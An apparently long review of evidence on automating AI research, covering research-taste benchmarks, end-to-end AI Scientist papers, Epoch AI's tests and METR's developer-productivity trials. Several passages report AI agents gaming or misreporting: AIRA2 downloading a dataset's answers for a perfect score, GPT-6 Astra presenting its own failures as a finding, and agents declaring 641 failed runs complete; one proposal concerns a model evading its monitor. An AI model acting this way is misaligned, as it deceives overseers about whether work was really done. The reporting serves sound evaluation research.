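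Hiding the test answers from an agent doesn't prevent every kind of false success. On AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 beat the best published result in 11 of 20 tasks, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found only six of those results clean. In a task with questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the original dataset, found the answers and scored a perfect 1.0. In other tasks it used pretrained models that had probably seen the test problems.

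The same doubt applies to the two records that Foster and colleagues report. Their agents reached 94.1% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 95.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Both solutions relied on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, whose training data may have included these well-known benchmarks.

### Stronger models and larger experiments

Foster and colleagues tested full runs with only one agent and one mid-sized open model. It isn't clear that a larger model would choose better. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters within the Qwen family. But GPT-5 did better than Qwen3.6-27B when Foster and colleagues asked both to choose the best finished solution from a search, although neither beat taking the solution with the highest validation score.

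A stronger model would also write better candidates. Selection would add little if most of its 15 proposals were good, because a random pick would do well, but it would add more if the proposals varied more widely, with more failures and a few excellent ideas. AIRA2's results suggest that the model can matter more than the choice among its proposals. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised AIRA2's 24-hour result from 71.8 to 81.5, more than twice the gain from running the old model for another two days.

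The experiments are also much smaller than a laboratory's. An AIRS-Bench run gets one GPU-day in total, a twelfth of what Hugging Face uses for a single pilot. When each experiment takes hundreds of GPU-days, avoiding a bad one saves far more computation, and the language model's own computation is negligible by comparison. But a laboratory working at that scale has fewer earlier results for the model to read, and its pilots are much smaller relative to the final run, so the method that does best in a pilot may do worse than others at full scale.

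Even in a small task, a short training run can make a good idea look bad, as happened in one of AIRA2's searches. The agent was training a model to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, and the score dropped when it had the model learn a second quantity as well. The agent noticed that training had stopped after 15 minutes of the nine hours available, while the error was still falling. It trained a larger model for longer and won a medal, which no earlier agent had managed in that contest. An agent that kept only improvements would have abandoned the idea, and a five-minute pilot could easily have led to the same mistake.

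## Judging research ideas and choosing problems

A researcher who picks a question to work on for the next six months gets no feedback like the score an agent sees within hours of choosing a program change to test. Jaffe and Sherburn left the choice of question out of TasteVal by assigning every participant a problem. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure this kind of choice, calls it "strategic taste".

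Measuring this ability requires a standard for what counts as a good choice. Researchers have used expert opinion, the later reception of published papers, and the results of acting on a choice. Models' scores depend heavily on the standard. Models do little better than guessing when they predict which safety proposals experts prefer, but the best ones can pick the more cited of two papers more than 80% of the time.

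### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each proposal, then wrote new proposals to answer them. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal would test whether a model that has seen records of its own monitoring evades the monitor better than a model that knows only the rules.

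Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time experienced researcher). Four of them scored each proposal and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were 5s.

The experts agreed surprisingly little. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with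 the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, and the other leading models did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test took place in August 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

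Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to a *q* of about 87%, and agreement of 53% to about 62%. At 77% agreement, even a perfect judge would match the chosen answers only 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. But the calculation fails if researchers share a mistaken belief, because they would then agree and both be wrong. A model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them.

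Recordings of the discussions suggest why experts differ. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. Settling the disagreements about expectations requires doing some of the research, and those about weighing may have no correct answer.

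The models also made mistakes that have little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals shared a question. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

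A model could also score well for the wrong reason. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers. When models saw examples of earlier preferences, they often looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked. A model trained on such data might learn three people's preferences instead of how to recognise good research.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used authors' own plans as the expert standard. Eight models read the goal and results of a recent machine learning paper, then chose between a next step its authors had recommended and one taken from a similar paper. Each of the 80 pairs appeared in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Counting each order separately, the best model agreed with the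 authors about 75% of the time.

Ten people who judged some of the same pairs, each shown in one order only, chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. However, a program that always picked the direction worded more like the project description would have been right for 80% of the pairs. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require judging which direction is worth pursuing.

### Predicting citations

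Citations provide a standard for judging research ideas without a panel of experts. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and their choices produced a second ranking.

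Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when asked only to pick the idea that would gain citations faster. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but could not say whether the models were worse than people because no people took the test.

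They also questioned using citations as the standard, since a paper may gain them through famous authors or access to large amounts of compute without being a better choice of problem. A researcher choosing a project has to avoid ideas that will fail, but the test contained almost none because the sample included only published papers with at least 20 citations.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers was cited more. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct picks.

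| Model | Correct on 1,000 test pairs | Correct on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Scientific Judge, based on Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4, without this training | 81.6% | |

The training data ended in 2024, so the model had learned something that applied to later papers. It also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same academic, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise work from famous groups.

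These results look much better than those of *TastyBench*, but the task was easier. The 38 papers in *TastyBench* came from one narrow area, whereas Tong and colleagues compared papers with clearly different citation counts. Their model also read abstracts, which usually report findings that someone deciding whether to start a project wouldn't have yet. Scientific Judge is therefore better evidence that models can review finished work than that they can choose problems.

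Tong and colleagues then used a smaller Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. Scientific Thinker writes a group of ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven would get a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

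A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when the judge used in training had not been trained on citation data. Most of the gain over the 50% expected by chance therefore came from learning to produce ideas that a language model prefers, and only 8.5 points came from the citation data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

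### Comparing ideas with later papers

Language models may be poor judges of research ideas. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had Llama 3.3 write 200 AI research ideas and compared them with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. For half of the ideas, the model started from an existing paper and searched the literature available before June 2023. For the other half, it received only a topic name.

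If an idea closely resembled one or more later papers, it received the score of the best of them:

score = 0.6 × *c* + 0.4 × *v*

where *c* is the paper's citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea that resembled no later paper scored 0.

When scored against later papers, the ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297, about 2.5 times the average of 0.119 for the others. A language model rated the two groups almost equally, with averages of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on a search, those it rated as more novel tended to score lower against later papers, with a correlation of −0.29. It gave 8 out of 10 to an ambitious plan for a game-theoretic framework for alignment that did not match any later paper.

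Jiang's score measures influence less well than the formula suggests. Of the ideas based on a search, 81% resembled a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Among ideas with a match, the average score was 0.37 for those based on a search and 0.28 for the others, so most of the 2.5-fold gap in overall average score arose because search-based ideas matched a later paper more often. The median score for ideas based on a search was 0.403, almost exactly what a match with a little-cited conference paper would earn.

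The test of foresight was also imperfect, because Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. One of the best-scoring ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023, which may have been in the training data. Jiang also acknowledges that the scoring favours conformity, since an idea that nobody pursued scores 0 even if it was excellent.

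A larger study shows that resemblance to later work can be badly misleading. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. It measured how closely the proposals resembled papers that researchers published in 2026, and used the resemblance among those papers as the human level. On average, the proposals reached only 18% of that level. Eleven reviewers also rated a sample of proposals and papers without knowing where each came from.

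The first four columns below show the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match on each part of the idea. The model rows come from proposals with an assigned topic. The last column gives reviewers' overall ratings across all four areas, from 0 to 100.

| Source of the possible matches | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
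| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 46.9 |

Llama 4 Scout's ideas came closest to what researchers later did, but reviewers gave them the lowest rating of the six models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas matched almost none of the later research, but their rating was close to that of the published papers. The choice of best model therefore depends on which measure an evaluator uses.

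Zhong and colleagues argue that AI proposals without a human counterpart were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers rated these proposals' expected success 26 points lower than that of human papers without an AI counterpart, compared with a 15-point gap between matched proposals and papers. But the gap in overall rating was 11 points in both cases. The papers had an advantage because their ideas had already survived experiments. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so some of their doubts may have been about the source.

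### Research designs and research questions

Zhong and colleagues concluded that models find the problems a field works on more easily than the approaches it takes. A test in political science suggested nearly the opposite. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Its benchmark, SnyderBench, compares the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall. The models first read summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste.

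Doctoral students and AI graders compared a model's proposal with a Snyder paper without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which question would teach more about American politics if nobody knew the answer. GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Early models often proposed just comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's published designs, often by finding natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected.

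The graders still found most of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in their field may not be a meaningful target, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The graders probably shared some preference, since the models would have won about half of the comparisons if all the graders had chosen at random, but that preference may have come mainly from the AI graders. Snyder's most cited papers also set a very high standard, because few researchers ask better questions.

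The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhong and colleagues counted an approach as a miss if it differed from what people did, even if it was just as good, while Hall and Myers asked whether the design would work. Hall and Myers also tested much stronger models, up to Fable 5.2, whereas *IdeaTaste* used mostly small ones. TasteVal's results for experiment design support the same conclusion as SnyderBench's. It is much less certain whether models choose good problems.

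### Judging choices by their results

The third standard is what happened after someone made a choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies it to small decisions in real research. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

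Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers' choices had room for improvement, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview's win rates were 64% and 20% on the two kinds of moments, it would win more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of all the researchers' decisions had room for improvement.

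The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models were given the same situations. But nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. The judge was also a Claude model, and may have favoured suggestions similar to those it would have made.

Carrying out research ideas is a stronger test than rating them. In work by Si and colleagues, cited by Zhong and colleagues, experts at first rated model-written ideas above human ones, but the gap narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out. Results also depend on who does the work, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the question was bad. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, agents made little progress on the questions of two unpublished papers.

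Judging research by its results can also favour safe projects over better ones. Suppose that a safe question has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit, and a long shot has a 5% chance of producing one worth 40. The long shot is worth 2 units on average and the safe question only 0.8. Yet if one researcher tries each, the safe question gives the better result 76% of the time. A researcher would have to try 14 long shots to have a better than even chance of at least one success. If each took six months, trying them one after another would take seven years, so a laboratory that judged its researchers or models by their last few projects would learn to prefer safe questions.

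Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It argues that AI could nonetheless speed up research greatly, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Though very uncertain, they attribute most of the efficiency gains from new methods to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. If a few choices matter that much, a laboratory could leave nearly all its research decisions to AI and still depend on people for most of its gains from new methods.

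## Complete research projects carried out by AI

A complete research project involves finding a question, designing and running experiments, and deciding what the results mean. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next, so an agent that handles each step well on its own can still produce a worthless paper. Several groups have tested agents on whole projects. The judges were conference reviewers, researchers who had written unpublished papers, or an organisation's own staff.

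### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI with university researchers, is the best-known system for carrying out complete research projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person names a research area, and a language model proposes batches of ideas, giving each idea a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The model then searches a database of papers and discards any idea that is too similar to existing work. Poor ideas can still pass this check if they are new.

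The system then runs experiments in one of two modes.

| | Template mode | Open-ended mode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human-written code for a known training run, such as a small transformer trained on Shakespeare | A broad theme; the system writes its own code |
| Order of experiments | Up to five, one after another | A tree search in four stages |
| Time limit per experiment | 2 hours | 1 hour |
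| Response to an error | Up to four attempts at a repair | Marks the experiment as faulty and may return to it later |

In open-ended mode, the system first gets a basic version working, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes components to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random seeds, which Fable 5.1 rarely did in TasteVal.

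To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for work to cite in up to 20 rounds. A model that can read images checks the figures. In open-ended mode, the whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

An Automated Reviewer then writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their human baseline came from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

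| Reviewer | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it also rejects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. The averages support this, but the two make opposite errors. Human reviewers reject many papers that another committee would accept, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. It gave higher scores to papers written with newer models or more compute. These scores are good evidence that the papers are improving but, because the reviewer is so lenient, weaker evidence that they are good.

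### Three papers at a workshop

The test with human reviewers took place at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and other limitations of deep learning. Yamada and colleagues gave the open-ended version the workshop's theme and submitted three of the resulting papers, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

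One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. It was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass this kind of review.

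People chose among the papers but did not edit them. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage, then selected the three submissions by checking that the topic suited the workshop, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. The success rate of one in three therefore applies to papers that people had screened, and the rate for unscreened papers could be much lower.

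The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three ordinary submissions, each with an independent 70% chance, would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time and 2.1 on average. The acceptance of one of the system's three papers shows that it can sometimes reach workshop standard, but three typical human papers would usually do better. The team's researchers thought that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

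Yamada and colleagues list the system's common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that didn't implement the main idea correctly, a lack of rigour, errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. They expect better models to fix many of the coding problems, but are less sure that AI will produce great conceptual leaps. Newer models alone may not fix the weak ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared systems that propose research and found that those built to carry out whole projects gave the most feasible ideas. The AI Scientist, running on the much newer GPT-5.4, gave the least original ones.

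### Agents that try similar ideas

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more varied ideas lead to better results for AI research agents. The researchers analysed about 11,000 runs on 75 Kaggle contests, covering six language models and two kinds of tree-search agent. Each agent began a task by drafting up to five solutions, and the researchers recorded which type of model the agent planned to train in each draft.

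They measured variety by Shannon entropy. If an agent plans to use architecture *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of its drafts, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An agent that always uses the same architecture has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses eight architectures equally often has an entropy of 3 bits. The agents ranged from roughly 2.5 to 4.5 bits, equivalent to using between 6 and 23 architectures equally often.

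Entropy correlated at 0.57 with the share of runs that won a medal, but this could just be because better language models both code better and know more techniques. The three stronger models used 3.5 architectures per task in their first drafts, while the three weaker ones used 2.8.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran a controlled test of two agents, both using the language model DeepSeek R1, on 22 contests. The agents' usual instructions were to produce varied solutions of increasing complexity. For the test, the researchers told them to produce similar solutions instead. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for one agent and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the other.

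About half of this drop came from two contests on converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with similar ideas kept trying to train the same model, T5, and running out of time. Agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other solutions to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from limiting the harm done by poor coding, and this benefit should shrink as models code better. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful because it also helps agents search more efficiently, but their experiment can't separate the two benefits.

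Variety does not help on every research task. Zou and colleagues found that its correlation with performance ranged from 0.84 to −0.20 across individual tasks. When a task has one clearly good approach, an agent may do better by settling on it quickly.

Agents also repeat themselves on problems closer to real research. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, all four methods that agents devised for continual learning combined the same two techniques under different names. The agents rarely looked for inspiration in the literature, although the instructions strongly encouraged it.

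### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used better-informed judges than workshop reviewers, who have a few hours for a paper and may not know its subject well. Its researchers gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the original authors grade the agent's answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from its training data.

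For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

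The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not return to the hypotheses they had abandoned. The criticism was useful, but they lacked the judgement to see which parts of it required starting over.

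Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of model or software probably does not explain the result.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested newer models on tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first results in October. Each task has a list of requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and the score is the percentage that the model's output meets. Only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task.

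Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

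Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November with six models. Graders scored the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmark scores therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the models did this work.

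In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Opus 4.8 had shown similar faults in its six-day projects. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, since it has to decide whether its own results are good enough.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

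Most evidence that AI could automate AI research comes from tasks with an exact score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that such evidence can mislead, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they object to forecasts that treat progress on checkable tasks as progress on research as a whole.

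Such a gap is plausible because trial and error and reinforcement learning both rely on scores, and neither works as well when the task is to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle a question or when to start over. Kapoor and colleagues cite as their main evidence the rejected papers on personas and tabular data, which come from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote.

Those papers show a gap in mid-2026. To show that it is growing, someone would have to test successive models on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations but have not yet done so. Where other groups have repeated tests of open-ended work, scores have risen fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional, according to human graders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance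 jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. However, these projects are mostly design, media and data work, and they come with a client's brief, so the agent doesn't have to find the problem.

Epoch AI's results are closer to research but harder to interpret. In the three weeks between its two reports, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82%, while the score of OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. If the two averages cover the same tasks, Anthropic made rapid progress on this work and OpenAI made none.

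Pass rates can also hide steady progress. Suppose a project must meet 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that improved from 65% to 82% would still fail almost every project, but a further improvement to 95% would let it complete more than a third. Agents could therefore be progressing rapidly towards acceptable papers even while their papers are still being rejected. But this calculation assumes that all requirements get easier together. If models still fail mainly on the requirements that need judgement, average scores could rise well above 82% while complete projects kept failing for lack of judgement. The evidence for a gap is good, but it does not yet show whether the gap is widening.

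### Why more papers need not mean faster progress

AI agents can already write far more papers than people can. This may not speed up research much, partly because the papers overlap. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas and found that the AI ideas were 7.5% narrower, scoring 0.554 on a measure of breadth compared with 0.599 for the human papers. Comparing ideas from different language models gave 0.570, so using several models would add only a little variety.

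Overlap between projects limits the benefit of running more of them. If agents choose at random among 20 equally likely ideas, 10 projects will test about 8 different ideas on average, while 100 projects will test nearly all 20, or about two and a half times as many.

Someone also has to find the good papers. If a researcher needs 100 hours to do a project and 10 hours to check an agent's paper, and one agent paper in ten is good, then checking takes 100 hours per good paper and saves no time. The Automated Reviewer could help by screening the papers first. If its error rates were the same as on the 2025 conference papers, about 15% of the papers it passed would be good, which would cut checking to about 66 hours per good paper, a speedup of 1.5. Writing ten times as many papers would not change the checking time per good paper. Raising the share of good papers from 10% to 20% would halve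 it, even without the reviewer.

Agents' own reports can't replace this checking. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, ten language models running in Claude Code ended 641 of 849 failed runs by reporting that the work was complete. AI judges can also be too generous. The Decoder reports that an AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index was almost three times the human score. Checking may also take longer as models improve. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* found that the model's remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

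A bad paper can also mislead readers as well as waste their time. After a few unsuccessful tests, the agent working on tabular data concluded that a model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting changed data. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". A laboratory that believed such a result might abandon a good method, and if many agents made the same mistake, their agreement could look like confirmation.

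## How much more individual researchers get done

AI agents still struggle with whole research projects, so laboratories mostly use them to help people who choose the questions and check the results. The benefit then depends on researcher uplift, the multiple by which AI raises a researcher's useful output. Estimates for Anthropic alone in the first half of 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4.

### The 2025 trial

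*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The 16 developers who took part had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

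Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80), but it had made them 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

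The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they didn't notice that it had slowed them down.

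Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. Machine learning researchers often write new code for a single experiment, where AI probably helps more. The models in the study are also long out of date. The finding about self-reports is less dated, and it matters because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's own impressions.

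### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

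An experiment can underestimate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour each and the other seven to 9 hours each. All ten then take 66 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If the developer leaves out the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining seven take 63 hours instead of 70, and the measured speedup is only about 1.1 times.

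METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the true effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this. It reanalyzed the same data and found a 6% speedup over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup would presumably have been even larger on the tasks that people refused to do without AI.

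A shorter, better-paid trial might keep more people in the group without AI. Researchers could also give everyone the same task, as METR did in its later pilot with Fable 5, though every participant there had an AI. In the meantime, METR has relied partly on surveys. Technical workers who answered its 2026 survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down, although the two groups were different. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

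### Eight times as much code

Laboratories' records of what their staff produce don't depend on anyone's impressions. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

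In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the increase might imply for researcher uplift. The calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

*Y* = *c*^*β* × *n*^(1 − *β*)

where *Y* is research output, *c* is the amount of code, *n* is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI speeds up only the coding, *n* stays the same and the uplift is 8^*β*. With half of research time spent on coding, that is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

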